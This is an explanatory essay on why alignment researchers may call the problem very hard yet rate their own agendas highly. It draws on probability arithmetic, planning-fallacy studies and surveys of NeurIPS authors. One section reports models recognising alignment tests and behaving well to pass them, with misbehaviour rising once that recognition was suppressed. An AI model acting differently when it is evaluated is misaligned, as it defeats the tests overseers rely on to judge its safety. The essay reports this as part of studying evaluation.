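# Do alignment researchers think the problem is very hard but their own approach likely to work?

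## What the question asks: hard problems, agendas and odds of success

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Many alignment researchers describe the problem as very hard and the field as behind schedule, yet some of them have given their own approach good odds of succeeding. Nobody knows how common it is to hold both views, because the main surveys of the field do not report both for the same person. Whether the two views are compatible depends on what a researcher means by "hard" and "succeed".

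### Alignment and its agendas

Definitions of alignment differ in emphasis. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current work mostly concerns behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research, emphasises what a system is "trying" to do. This can differ from what its behaviour suggests, since a system may behave well in tests for reasons that would lead it to behave badly elsewhere. ARC expects today's training methods to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough.

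An agenda is a sustained line of research with its own account of how it would help solve alignment. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) catalogues the field's agendas and gives many of them a "theory of change", the steps leading from the research to safer AI. Agendas vary widely in size. The review estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on routinely adjusting models based on their outputs, and between 10 and 50 on removing dangerous knowledge from trained models.

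ARC's own agenda is theoretical. Its researchers want to use a neural network's internal structure to work out how often it does something dangerous. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and count, but this works badly for rare events. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a random test of a million inputs will miss the fault about 999 times in 1,000. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, ARC's current technical goal is a method that predicts a network's outputs by reasoning and is certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. If the method also works for properties that matter to safety, it could support automated alignment methods that people can understand and that come with worst-case guarantees.

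Mechanistic interpretability is an experimental agenda whose practitioners try to find out which internal parts of a trained network produce which behaviour. A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another network's internal activity as a short list of features that researchers hope are meaningful. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it has since stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely and now picks narrower problems where it can measure results.

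### Why researchers get little clear feedback

Alignment researchers cannot test their methods on the systems that worry them most, because nobody has built those systems yet. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its 2023 strategy statement *Core views on AI safety* that a world where alignment is unsolvable might look just like one where it is easy until very powerful AI exists. The company also compares the problem to chess, where a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but not vice versa.

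Tests on existing models give some evidence about alignment, but models have begun to make it less reliable by recognising when they are being tested. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's account, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern that tracked this recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Bengio and colleagues report that the evaluation group Apollo Research saw so many signs of test recognition in a later model, Claude 4.6, that it concluded its tests could not offer reliable evidence of actual alignment.

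Measures of progress within an agenda can be just as hard to interpret. The DeepMind team and others improved sparse autoencoders on a standard score, approximation error, which measures how much is lost when the autoencoder rewrites a network's activity. Zero error would have been wonderful, but nobody knew what a lower but non-zero error implied about the technique's usefulness. The team thinks it learned little about this either way in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential early paper on the method.

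Well-informed people can look at the same field and choose opposite research directions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully understand networks and towards work that could help safety immediately or within 18 months. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the outlook may be far better than Cammarata had feared. The two positions are partly compatible, since Lindsey's reasons include urgent demand for present-day safety work and Cammarata offers a working hypothesis. Still, such different positions would be less likely to coexist if the field had good feedback on what works.

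### Olah's scale of difficulty

The common picture of "hard" in this debate is a graph by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, that shows how differently people rate the difficulty of alignment. It has five labels:

- *Trivial*.
- *Steam engine*: early boilers often exploded, and engineers made them safe through long trial and correction.
- *Apollo programme*: a vast and expensive project, but one that a government could push forward with money and staff.
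- *P versus NP*: the question, which Stephen Cook framed in 1971, of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Extra money does little for a problem of this sort, which waits on a new idea.
- *Impossible*.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says the two easiest labels describe a world where developers need only train away misbehaviour they can easily detect. He thinks Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible, partly because people have no reliable way to check the work of systems smarter than themselves.

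*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a recent case for the far end, that alignment cannot be solved. It draws on results in computer science showing that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can decide in every case whether the system meets a given alignment requirement on all possible inputs. These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee, but they are of little use in predicting how any particular system will behave. Großmann grants that they leave room for success on narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

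A problem's difficulty does not by itself determine the odds of solving it. The Apollo program was enormously hard, and it succeeded. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that humanity would probably still fail at that level of difficulty unless governments and developers took the risk of extinction more seriously. Someone who calls alignment "very hard" has therefore not given a *field estimate*, which is their probability that anyone at all will solve it in time.

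### Three things an agenda's success could mean

A researcher's probability that their own agenda will succeed (the *own-agenda estimate*) means nothing until they specify exactly which outcome counts as success (the *success event*). People commonly use three different success events and switch between them.

*Technical success* means the agenda reaches its research goal. For ARC, that would be a method that matches sampling. For an interpretability team, it might be a tool that reliably extracts a hidden goal that colleagues trained into a model.

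*Risk reduction* means that the result materially lowers the chance of a catastrophe. For that to happen, the method has to work and keep working on stronger systems, developers have to adopt it, and it has to address a danger that other safeguards would miss.

*Full solution* means that the agenda solves alignment in time. Some researchers doubt that any agenda could do this alone. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single brilliant idea will solve AI safety, and that it will take many imperfect layers of defence that cover each other's gaps. Großmann goes further, arguing that safety is an ongoing challenge that nobody will ever solve once and for all. A forecaster who accepts that objection can instead predict a checkable outcome, such as "no catastrophe from misaligned AI before 2050".

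### The arithmetic

Take full solution first. Every future in which the agenda succeeds is then also a future in which somebody solves alignment, so

$$P(\text{my agenda solves alignment}) \le P(\text{anyone solves alignment}).$$

A researcher who gives the field a 20% chance of fully solving alignment and their own agenda a 40% chance of doing so has contradicted themselves. Inside information can't reconcile the two estimates, because if it justifies 40% for the agenda, the field's chance must be at least 40% too.

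The bound does not apply to technical success, so a researcher can consistently think their agenda will probably succeed and that alignment will probably not be solved in time. Suppose they give their agenda a 60% chance of reaching its research goal. They think alignment has a 15% chance of being solved in time if the agenda reaches that goal, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Their field estimate is then $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.11$, or 11%.

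Similarly, an agenda that aims to reduce risk can have a reasonable chance of success while catastrophe remains likely, unless the promised reduction is very large. If an agenda had an even chance of cutting the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 72%, the overall probability would still be 76%, though such a cut would be a major achievement by the standards of most research. The same applies to layered defence. If safety required five independent layers to work and each had an 80% chance, every team could be confident about its own layer, but the chance of all five working would be $0.8^5$, about 33%.

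Suppose 20 teams each give their own agenda a 40% chance of fully solving alignment, and all 20 estimates are correct. The chance that at least one agenda succeeds then depends on how strongly the agendas tend to succeed or fail together.

If they all succeed or fail together, the answer is 40%, and it cannot be lower. If they are independent, the chance that all of them fail is $0.6^{20}$, or about 0.004%, which leaves a chance above 99.99% that at least one succeeds. And if only one of them can succeed, say because they rest on rival theories of what goes wrong, the 20 probabilities can add up to no more than 100%. Their true average is then at most 5%, and teams that say 40% are too high by a factor of eight or more on average. (If the field's true chance is only 20%, the ceiling on the average falls to 1%.)

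The agendas' success could be perfectly correlated if, say, there were a 40% chance that alignment lies near the easy end of Olah's scale, where any serious agenda would work, and none would work otherwise. But different agendas seem likelier to succeed in different scenarios. Anthropic expected to make progress in "medium-easy" scenarios by iterating on existing training methods, whereas in "medium-hard" ones it thought success at mechanistic interpretability was the most promising route. The more the agendas differ in this way, the more the field's chance of success exceeds that of any single agenda. Twenty sound estimates of 40% for a full solution would therefore imply a field estimate of at least 40%, and probably a good deal more, which is hard to reconcile with pessimism about the field.

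A group can also be wrong even if each member's beliefs are consistent. If only one agenda can succeed, each of 20 researchers could still give their own agenda a 40% chance and all its rivals together 10%, for a 50% chance that the field succeeds. The 20 researchers cannot all be right, but questioning just one of them would not reveal the error.

### Judging a forecast

Probabilities can be coherent, obeying every rule of arithmetic, and still be badly off. A higher standard is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 40 in 100 of the things a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 40% come true. One failed agenda does not refute a 40% estimate, so testing calibration requires many forecasts with clear outcomes. Forecasts about technical goals can meet this need, but a full solution to alignment happens at most once, so nobody can build a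 track record by forecasting it.

A researcher can estimate a project's odds of success in two ways. An *inside view* starts from the details of the project, such as the theory behind it, early results, remaining obstacles and the team's skill. An *outside view* starts from how often similar past projects, the *reference class*, have succeeded. Anthropic used both in 2023. It took an outside view when it conceded that nearly everyone who has thought their own work might be among history's biggest developments has been wrong. It still judged that its evidence about AI progress, an inside view, was strong enough to warrant serious preparation.

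Neither method is enough on its own. The inside view uses knowledge that outsiders lack, but it comes from the people most invested in the project. The outside view depends on the choice of reference class, which is disputable for a new kind of research. ARC's programme could be grouped with attempts to prove difficult theorems, new machine-learning techniques or earlier alignment agendas, and there is no reason to expect all three to have the same success rate.

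### Four views and where they part

People who accept all of this arithmetic still disagree about why alignment researchers are pessimistic about the problem but hopeful about their own agendas. One view is that they overrate their agendas, as people commonly overrate their own projects. A second is that there is no contradiction, because researchers may be backing long shots or predicting success at narrower goals, and they know things about their agendas that others do not. A third is that overconfidence may be an error in the individual but still good for the field, because it keeps people working on a wide range of approaches. A fourth is that researchers are too pessimistic about the problem, and their hopes for their own agendas are closer to the truth.

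They disagree on four points of fact. The most basic is what researchers say about their own odds, since the charge that they overrate their approaches is much weaker if hardly anyone gives high odds to a full solution. The second is how earlier agendas turned out compared with what their leaders predicted. The third is whether confidence distorts how people and money are divided among agendas, and in which direction, because the argument that confidence helps the field depends on this. The fourth is whether any known method makes forecasts about research more accurate. If none does, even a proven bias would be hard to correct.

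## The view that researchers overrate their own agendas

Some people in alignment say that researchers can fool themselves about their own work. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (So8res, 2023) is a short, unimpressed reply by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, to an essay that was hopeful about alignment. In December 2023, a commenter on the post mentioned a recent conversation with a long-time researcher who believed they had a major breakthrough and would be able to solve alignment. The commenter was wary of the claim because researchers "can trick themselves into thinking they have a breakthrough when they don't" and the field has unusually little feedback.

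The story is weak evidence by itself. The commenter named nobody, did not describe the breakthrough, and told the story to make a different point, that people who worry about alignment are not all pessimists. Better evidence for this view comes from outside alignment. For decades, psychologists and economists have compared people's forecasts for their own projects with what happened, and the forecasts are usually too optimistic. Several of the likely reasons apply at least as well to someone with an alignment agenda.

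### Planning from the inside

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for people's confidence that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects have run late. The Sydney Opera House is a common example. In 1957 its planners expected to finish it in early 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

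Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, distinguish this error from general optimism. People who commit it hold "relatively pessimistic general theories" about projects but make optimistic forecasts for their current one. In their example, an academic takes a full briefcase home on Friday expecting to finish everything, despite knowing that they have never got past the first job or two on any earlier weekend. A researcher who thinks that most alignment agendas will fail, but that their own will probably work, has beliefs of this form.

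The first of their five studies asked 37 psychology students in the last term of an honours thesis when they would hand it in, and the course coordinator recorded when they did. On average the students expected to need another 33.9 days but took 55.5, about 64% longer. (That average excludes four students who had still not finished two semesters later.) Fewer than a third finished by their best-guess date. Fewer than half finished even by the date they gave when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could.

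Asking researchers to be more pessimistic might not make their predictions more accurate. The students' worst-case dates were less biased than their best guesses but no more accurate, missing by an average of 23.2 days compared with 22.6. Presumably the extra days reduced the errors for slow students but increased them for quick ones.

Buehler and colleagues argue that people do this because they forecast by telling themselves a story about how they will do the task. When the team had students think aloud while predicting, the students talked mainly about the steps ahead and said little about how earlier tasks had gone. An alignment agenda lends itself to this way of thinking because its theory of change is already a story with steps. Suppose there are five steps and the researcher gives each an 85% chance, assuming the earlier ones work. The whole agenda then has a 44% chance. If the true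 figure for each step is 70%, the whole has a 17% chance. Overestimating each step by 15 percentage points therefore more than doubles the overall estimate, and the story still leaves out any obstacle that nobody has thought of.

People's earlier failures ought to correct their predictions, but they can find reasons to disregard them. It is often unclear which past projects count as similar. People also attribute old failures to causes that won't recur. In two of the studies, students blamed their missed predictions on external, temporary causes specific to the occasion. Someone who blames a delay on visiting in-laws, for example, may see no reason to expect a delay next time.

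Alignment researchers can often find a separate reason why each earlier agenda failed. A researcher might say that one used models that were too small, another assumed the wrong kind of AI, and a third ran out of money. These explanations could all be true, but the next agenda may well fail for a reason of its own, which its founder cannot yet know.

Kahneman saw this happen to a team he belonged to, as he and Dan Lovallo recounted in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). The team was writing a school curriculum, and its members privately estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how comparable teams had done. The expert replied that about 40% had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. His own estimate had been in the same range as everybody else's. The team finished eight years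 later. The expert had the information for an outside view when he made his estimate, but he didn't use it until Kahneman asked about other teams.

### Founders and their rivals

The leader of a research agenda is in some ways more like a business founder than a student writing a thesis. The main risk with a thesis is that it will be late, whereas a business or an agenda can fail outright after years of work.

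Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 people in the United States who had recently become business owners. On average, the owners put the odds that their own business would succeed at 8.1 out of 10, and the odds for "any business like yours" at 5.9 out of 10. A third called their own success certain. About 68% rated their own chances above those of similar firms, and 5% rated them below.

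It is hard to say exactly how wrong the 8.1 was. Earlier research suggested that between 50% and 71% of businesses close or change hands within five years, which would put the true figure no higher than 5. But a firm can change hands because it is doing well, and the typical owner in the survey had already lasted a year. Cooper and colleagues also did not yet know what became of these firms. The gap between the two answers is stronger evidence of over-optimism. Unless the owners who took part were unusually good, their chances could not on average be more than two points in ten better than those of businesses like their own. Later researchers have compared founders' expectations with how their firms did, and *Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival* describes over-optimism around and after market entry as a particularly prominent finding.

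Cooper and colleagues also checked whether the more confident owners had better reasons for confidence. They took nine factors that earlier studies had linked to success, among them education, experience, starting capital and the number of partners. Together these explained about 1% of the variation in the owners' odds for themselves. Badly prepared owners were about as hopeful as well prepared ones, and people who had been in business for 16 months or more were no more or less hopeful than people who had just begun. This matters for alignment, because the natural defence of a confident researcher is that they know things about their agenda that outsiders do not. If the founders' confidence had come from knowledge of that kind, it should have been noticeably higher among those with more in their favour. (The test is only as good as the nine factors, and the research behind them was patchy.)

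Founders can also misjudge their competitors. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, studied this with a laboratory game. Players decided, without seeing each other's choices, whether to enter a market where the top few entrants would share $50 and the rest would lose $10 each. Chance determined the ranking in some rounds, and skill at puzzles or trivia determined it in others. More people entered when skill counted. The effect was strongest in sessions where the experimenters had told people in advance that skill would matter, so most of those who came thought they were skilled.

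Camerer and Lovallo call the mistake *reference-group neglect*. A player who thinks "I'm good at trivia" may well be right, but forgets that the other players volunteered for the same reason, so being better than the average person gives no advantage over them.

An alignment researcher makes the same mistake by expecting to succeed because of their own ability. Many of the people whose agendas stalled were cleverer and more careful than most people in machine learning, and took the danger more seriously. The researcher may share these qualities, but those people are the right comparison, so the qualities are no reason to expect a better result than theirs. The game differs from alignment research in that it had a fixed number of prizes, whereas one team's progress on alignment can help another's. The parallel is closest when each team believes that its own theory of the problem is correct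 and the rival theories are wrong.

### Motive, money and who gets heard

None of this requires anyone to want a particular answer, but alignment researchers plainly do want one. Cooper and colleagues suspected that the owners they studied showed *post-decisional bolstering*, which means rating an option more highly after choosing it. Researchers have observed this in people who had just chosen a job, a political candidate or a horse to bet on. Someone who has given up another career to work on an agenda has committed far more than someone betting on a horse.

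The argument also has an economic version. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* argues that people underestimate tasks because they enjoy looking forward to an easy one, and that this pleasure outweighs the average harm from planning badly. If so, false beliefs should be most attractive when they are most comforting and their consequences come late. Alignment meets both conditions well. A person who thinks AI may kill everyone has an unusually strong reason to hope their own work will prevent it, and if it can't, they may not find out for decades.

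The same work reviews experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced the planning fallacy and paying them to finish quickly made it worse. Since incentives affect the error, the way research is funded is relevant. Grant-makers pay for work that sounds promising, and leaders who want to hire good people have to persuade them that the agenda might succeed, but hardly anyone is paid for stating its odds correctly. Buehler and colleagues mention that backers of large public projects may deliberately understate cost and time to win approval. Even if alignment researchers do nothing like this, sincere enthusiasts will tend to raise money more easily than sincere doubters.

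Selection can produce overconfident founders even if people are unbiased as a group. Suppose many researchers assess an idea with a 10% chance of success, and their estimates are spread evenly between 1% and 19%. The average estimate is right. But if only those who put the chance above 15% think the idea is worth several years of their lives, everyone who works on it will overrate it, and so will a visitor who relies on their opinion. (This is related to the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the option that looks best to turn out worse than estimated.) The Association for Psychological Science's *The Kryptonite of Smart Decisions* summarises three experiments that offer some support for the assumption that more confident people are more likely to take up the work. The better people believed they were at a task relative to others, the more likely they were to choose to compete at it.

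### Scientists predicting the fate of their own papers

In the study closest to alignment, *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed machine-learning researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's top conferences. Within two weeks of the deadline, they asked each author for the probability that each of their papers would be accepted. They received 9,907 answers, covering 6,278 of the 9,034 papers submitted.

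The median answer was 70%. The conference accepted 25.8%.

The question included the fact that NeurIPS had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. Yet the authors typically gave their own paper more than three times that chance of acceptance, and more than 5% of answers were 100%.

When authors gave their paper a 35% chance or less of being accepted, their predictions matched the results quite well. Above 35%, the predictions had no relation to the results, so a paper whose author said 90% was on the whole no more likely to be accepted than one whose author said 40%.

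Part of the error was probably in judging the reviewers rather than the paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes an experiment in which the organisers sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. Since each committee accepted about a quarter of its submissions, a paper accepted by one had only about an even chance with the other. The typical author was therefore more confident than they should have been even if one committee had already accepted the paper. An author can be right that the work is good and still forget how much acceptance depends on luck. An alignment researcher could similarly be right that a method works but overestimate its chance of making the world safer, because developers may not adopt it.

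The survey got answers for only about 27% of the possible author-and-paper pairs, though the papers it covered did about as well as submissions generally. Rastogi and colleagues also worry that some authors may have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers, despite promises of privacy. Neither problem looks big enough to explain the 44-point gap. Gardner and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much smaller survey of authors at an engineering-education conference in 2010 and 2011, where 75% rated their own paper above the average of its reviewers' ratings.

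### Who forecasts their own work well

Some groups show less of this kind of bias than others, so it is worth asking whether alignment researchers have it. The differences also suggest what helps reduce it.

Experience of other people's results seems to help a little. Rastogi and colleagues scored predictions by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so that lower is better. Authors whom the conference had invited to be area chairs, the people who oversee reviewers, scored 0.33. Those it had invited as ordinary reviewers scored 0.36, a difference small enough to be chance, and both groups did better than authors it had not invited at all. These are people who have probably watched a good many papers succeed and fail. Yet anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time, and about 0.19 by repeating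 the acceptance rate. The most experienced people in the survey would have improved their forecasts by ignoring everything they knew about their own papers. (In Gardner's survey, with its 60 respondents, academic rank made no difference to accuracy.)

Plenty of feedback does not guarantee good forecasts either. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul power station equipment, although the work was routine and easy to measure. In laboratory tasks such as planning a round of errands, people kept overestimating how much they could do, even after repeated evidence that they had been wrong.

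The clearest success in this literature came in the fourth study by Buehler and colleagues, where the optimistic bias disappeared among students who were told to connect relevant past experiences with the prediction they were about to make. Students have plenty of such experience because they have assignments every few weeks, each with a clear finishing date. The result suggests that people can forecast their own work without bias when they have a relevant record and somebody makes them look at it. Whether researchers can use a similar remedy is a separate question.

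People do still know something about their own projects. The thesis students' predictions correlated strongly with the actual dates (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so those who expected to take longer generally took longer. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time, which is better than chance and not bad given how noisy the decisions were. Co-authors ranking the same pair of joint papers agreed at about the same rate. So a researcher may be a fair judge of which of their ideas is best and still be much too hopeful about all of them.

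In the fifth study, observers who predicted when another person would finish a task made more use of that person's past record. They also erred, but in the opposite direction, expecting the task to take longer than it did. Alignment researchers are often scathing about one another's agendas. This evidence suggests that critics may notice something an agenda's own team has missed, but they could also be underestimating its chance of success.

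The finding that fits this view least well is that people can be underconfident when a task looks hard. *Overconfidence*, a chapter in Jason Collins's online book on behavioural economics, describes an entry experiment by Moore and colleagues (2007) that varied how difficult an industry looked. Too many people entered when it looked easy, but too few did when it looked hard, because they underrated themselves against the competition. Alignment researchers say their problem is extremely hard, so by this logic they should be too modest.

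The objection has some force, but only against the claim that researchers rate themselves too highly relative to others, which is the comparison Moore and colleagues measured. A person can be too modest in that comparison and still be far too hopeful in absolute terms. Suppose a researcher gives their own agenda a 10% chance and a rival's 20%, and the true chance of each is 2%. They have placed themselves too low and overestimated their own odds fivefold. The result on hard tasks weakens the argument from reference-group neglect but not the one from the planning fallacy. It may also help to explain why some people never start an agenda.

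### How far the evidence carries over to alignment

NeurIPS authors learned their result four months after the deadline, and it is clear whether a thesis has been submitted. An alignment agenda, by contrast, may run for a decade without any comparable moment, and its supporters can disagree in good faith about whether it worked. On balance this should make the bias worse, since a researcher who never gets a clear result never has to confront a wrong forecast. The example of the power-station engineers weakens this argument, because if people learn so little from feedback, lacking it may not make their forecasts much worse.

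A second difference is that the people in these studies mostly had a base rate and ignored it. NeurIPS told its authors the acceptance rate, and the students could remember their earlier assignments. Alignment agendas have no established success rate. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay by Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about alignment, recommends asking how long similar projects took and accepting the answer, however bad. But this advice is for work that is broadly similar to a class of earlier projects, and alignment has no agreed reference class, so it is harder to accuse a researcher of neglecting the outside view. Researchers may still be overrating their agendas, since the lack of a base rate doesn't make the inside view more reliable.

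Social pressure could lead researchers to overstate or understate their odds. The NeurIPS authors answered in confidence, whereas a leader who publicly gives odds for an agenda is speaking partly to funders and possible recruits, and has more reason to overstate them. But many people in alignment respect pessimism and are quick to mock a claimed solution, which gives researchers a reason to understate their odds that restaurant founders don't have. Nobody has measured which pressure is stronger.

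The size of the error to expect depends on what the researcher is predicting. The NeurIPS survey is a reasonable guide for technical goals with a deadline, such as building a tool within two years that can extract a hidden goal from a model. The people are similar, perhaps even some of the same ones, and the outcome is known fairly soon. In the survey, the predicted rate was 70% and the actual rate was 26%, an error of nearly a factor of three.

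Above 35%, the authors' estimates were unrelated to their results, so the right correction moves a stated 40% and a stated 90% to roughly the same number, near the base rate, instead of dividing each by three. For alignment, that would mean largely disregarding how confident an agenda's leader is and asking how often comparable technical goals have been met, which someone would need to count.

An error of this size can distort a researcher's estimate for their own agenda much more than their estimate for the field. The researcher discussed earlier gave their agenda a 60% chance of reaching its research goal, and their field estimate was 11%. If the agenda's real chance is 25% and nothing else changes, the field estimate falls only to 7.5%. This is one reason why researchers can be this overconfident about their own work and still be pessimistic about the problem.

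Delay could do more damage than outright failure. If alignment research overran as the students' theses did, a five-year plan would take a little over eight years. In most fields that would only be embarrassing, but success in alignment usually depends on finishing in time. If dangerous systems arrive in year six, an agenda that works perfectly in year eight has failed. A researcher can therefore be right about every technical step and still badly overrate the agenda by misjudging the schedule.

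None of these studies can be used to estimate how much researchers overrate their chances of fully solving alignment. The threefold error at NeurIPS partly reflects an acceptance rate of about one in four, which means authors could not have overestimated by much more than a factor of four on average. Overestimates can be larger when success is rarer. The independent researcher John Wentworth once gave his own plan better than even odds of working in time. If the true chance were 2%, his estimate would be at least 25 times too high, and no survey of conference papers could have revealed that.

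In the same data, NeurIPS authors who gave their papers a 35% chance of acceptance or less were about right. They were a small minority, though, and the cut-off below which estimates are accurate would presumably be lower for something rarer than getting a paper accepted. Someone who works on an agenda while giving it a 5% chance of solving alignment may still be mistaken, but the results for authors who said 70% are poor evidence of that.

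## The view that there is no contradiction: long shots, inside knowledge and selection

People who see no contradiction often say that many alignment researchers do not expect their own agenda to work. On this view, the researchers think it has a small chance of preventing an enormous loss, and that nothing else they could do has a better chance.

### Working on long shots

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about alignment, has used two thresholds for judging ideas, according to someone who answered for MIRI in an online discussion with input from colleagues. If an idea offers even "a tiny scrap of hope" and has room for more money, MIRI makes sure it gets some, whether the work happens at MIRI or elsewhere. If an idea offers a significant amount of hope, the whole organisation focuses on it. At the time of the discussion, several ideas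 passed the lower threshold but none passed the higher one.

MIRI could therefore support an agenda while giving it very low odds of success. It was no more optimistic about the field as a whole. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* calls it very unlikely that alignment research will move fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's pessimism about the agenda is consistent with its pessimism about the field.

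Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, is less gloomy about both the problem and the agenda. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and gives a similar figure for an AI takeover. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He expects ARC's work over the next few years to lower the risk of takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

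That cut of 0.4 percentage points is an average over success and failure. If all of it came from the 10% of cases where ARC succeeds, the average cut in those cases would be 4 points, a fifth of the total risk of 20 points. Christiano also counts some smaller benefits, so the true figure for full success should be a little lower. The cut is well below 20 points because success might not remove all the danger, and because ARC might have succeeded even without doing the work now. Christiano still thinks very few other opportunities compare with this work.

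Someone in another online discussion gave a more general reason why the field is unlikely to make a difference. If alignment is easy, it will happen with very little thought from anyone, and if it is extraordinarily hard, the field will fail. But they argued that even a 0.1% chance of making the difference would be "extremely worthwhile".

The same reasoning applies to a single agenda. Imagine a team that must choose what to do for the next five years. It could improve an existing monitoring method, which has a 90% chance of lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.05 percentage points. Or it could pursue a new theory that has a 1% chance of working and winning adoption, and would then lower the probability by 10 points. The expected reductions are

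$$0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.045 \text{ points} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.01 \times 10 = 0.1 \text{ points}.$$

With eight billion people alive, the monitoring work would save 3.6 million lives in expectation and the theory would save 8 million. The theory is therefore the better choice by a factor of about two, even though it will almost certainly fail.

The weak point in this argument is the 1% estimate. If the true chance is 0.1%, the theory is worth 0.01 points and the monitoring work is more than four times as good. Hardly anyone can distinguish 1% from 0.1% by intuition, and it would take hundreds of similar forecasts to show which figure was right. A researcher who claims a small chance of success is therefore not being inconsistent, but could still be overestimating that chance tenfold.

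Shimi (2022), in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, defends hope without relying on huge stakes. Shimi, who wrote the essay at the alignment company Conjecture, would not bet on any current proposal but thinks the field is making progress. Shimi argues that these views are consistent because research usually advances through ideas that turn out to be partly right. The Copernican system, for example, at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the Ptolemaic system it replaced. An agenda can therefore fail on its own terms and still contribute part of the eventual answer. Shimi reviews seven agendas and finds something useful in each, despite having doubts about them all.

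One reader replied that the historical comparison is too generous. Ideas that look like garbage sometimes solve an important problem, but alignment researchers need ideas that solve this particular one. They also have a deadline, which Shimi called tight and put at 5 to 15 years. The reply seems right to me about the odds, because few of the many useful failures in the history of science had to be useful by a given date.

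### Why researchers rate their own agenda highest

Researchers choose their agendas, so those who think interpretability is the best bet will tend to join interpretability teams. The people working on any agenda should therefore give it higher odds of success than other researchers do, even if nobody's opinion changed after joining. Christiano considers ARC's approach the best single backup plan if existing methods fail, and gives this as a reason for passing up other jobs to lead it.

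The economist Eric Van den Steen shows in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004) that people who start from different assumptions, and who each choose the action they think most likely to succeed, will tend to choose actions whose chances they have overestimated, even if nobody is vain or careless. An earlier version, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), uses the same mechanism to explain why every member of a group may think they are the best in it.

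Researchers may also know things about their agenda that outsiders don't, such as unpublished results. Suppose 100 teams each start with a 10% chance of success. After a year, half get results that raise their chance to 18%, and the other half give up after their results lower it to 2%. The 50 remaining teams each estimate their chance at 18%, which is accurate because about nine of them will succeed. An outsider who has seen none of the results still estimates 10%.

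This explanation has limits. If every team starts with a 10% chance of success, their honest updated estimates must still average 10%, so no more than one in five can ever have good reason to say 50%. Inside knowledge also includes bad news. ARC's researchers, for instance, say they cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to their own standard.

Private information can also make most people rate themselves above average without any of them making a mistake. Benoît and Dubra argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that "better than average" answers alone therefore cannot show overconfidence. Suppose 50 of 100 drivers are safe and never crash, and each of the other 50 has an even chance of crashing this year. About 25 will crash. The remaining 75 should each put their chance of being a safe driver at 50 in 75, or two-thirds, above the 50% for drivers in general.

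Private information could therefore explain why most of the business owners surveyed by Cooper and colleagues rated their own chances above those of similar firms. But it cannot so easily explain the gap between the average rating they gave themselves and the average they gave similar firms, because even with private information the drivers' beliefs average 50%, the correct figure.

Uncertainty about a task's difficulty can have a similar effect. *Bayesian Overconfidence* presents a model by Healy and Moore in which people do not know how hard a task is. The model reproduces several familiar patterns of overconfidence without assuming any psychological bias. If alignment is harder than anyone had reason to expect, careful people could overestimate their progress because they started from reasonable expectations.

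### The optimizer's curse

A researcher who chooses the best-looking agenda has good reason to rate it above average, but not as far above average as it looks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that because every estimate contains some error, an option is more likely to come top if its error is favourable. The top option therefore tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate was unbiased.

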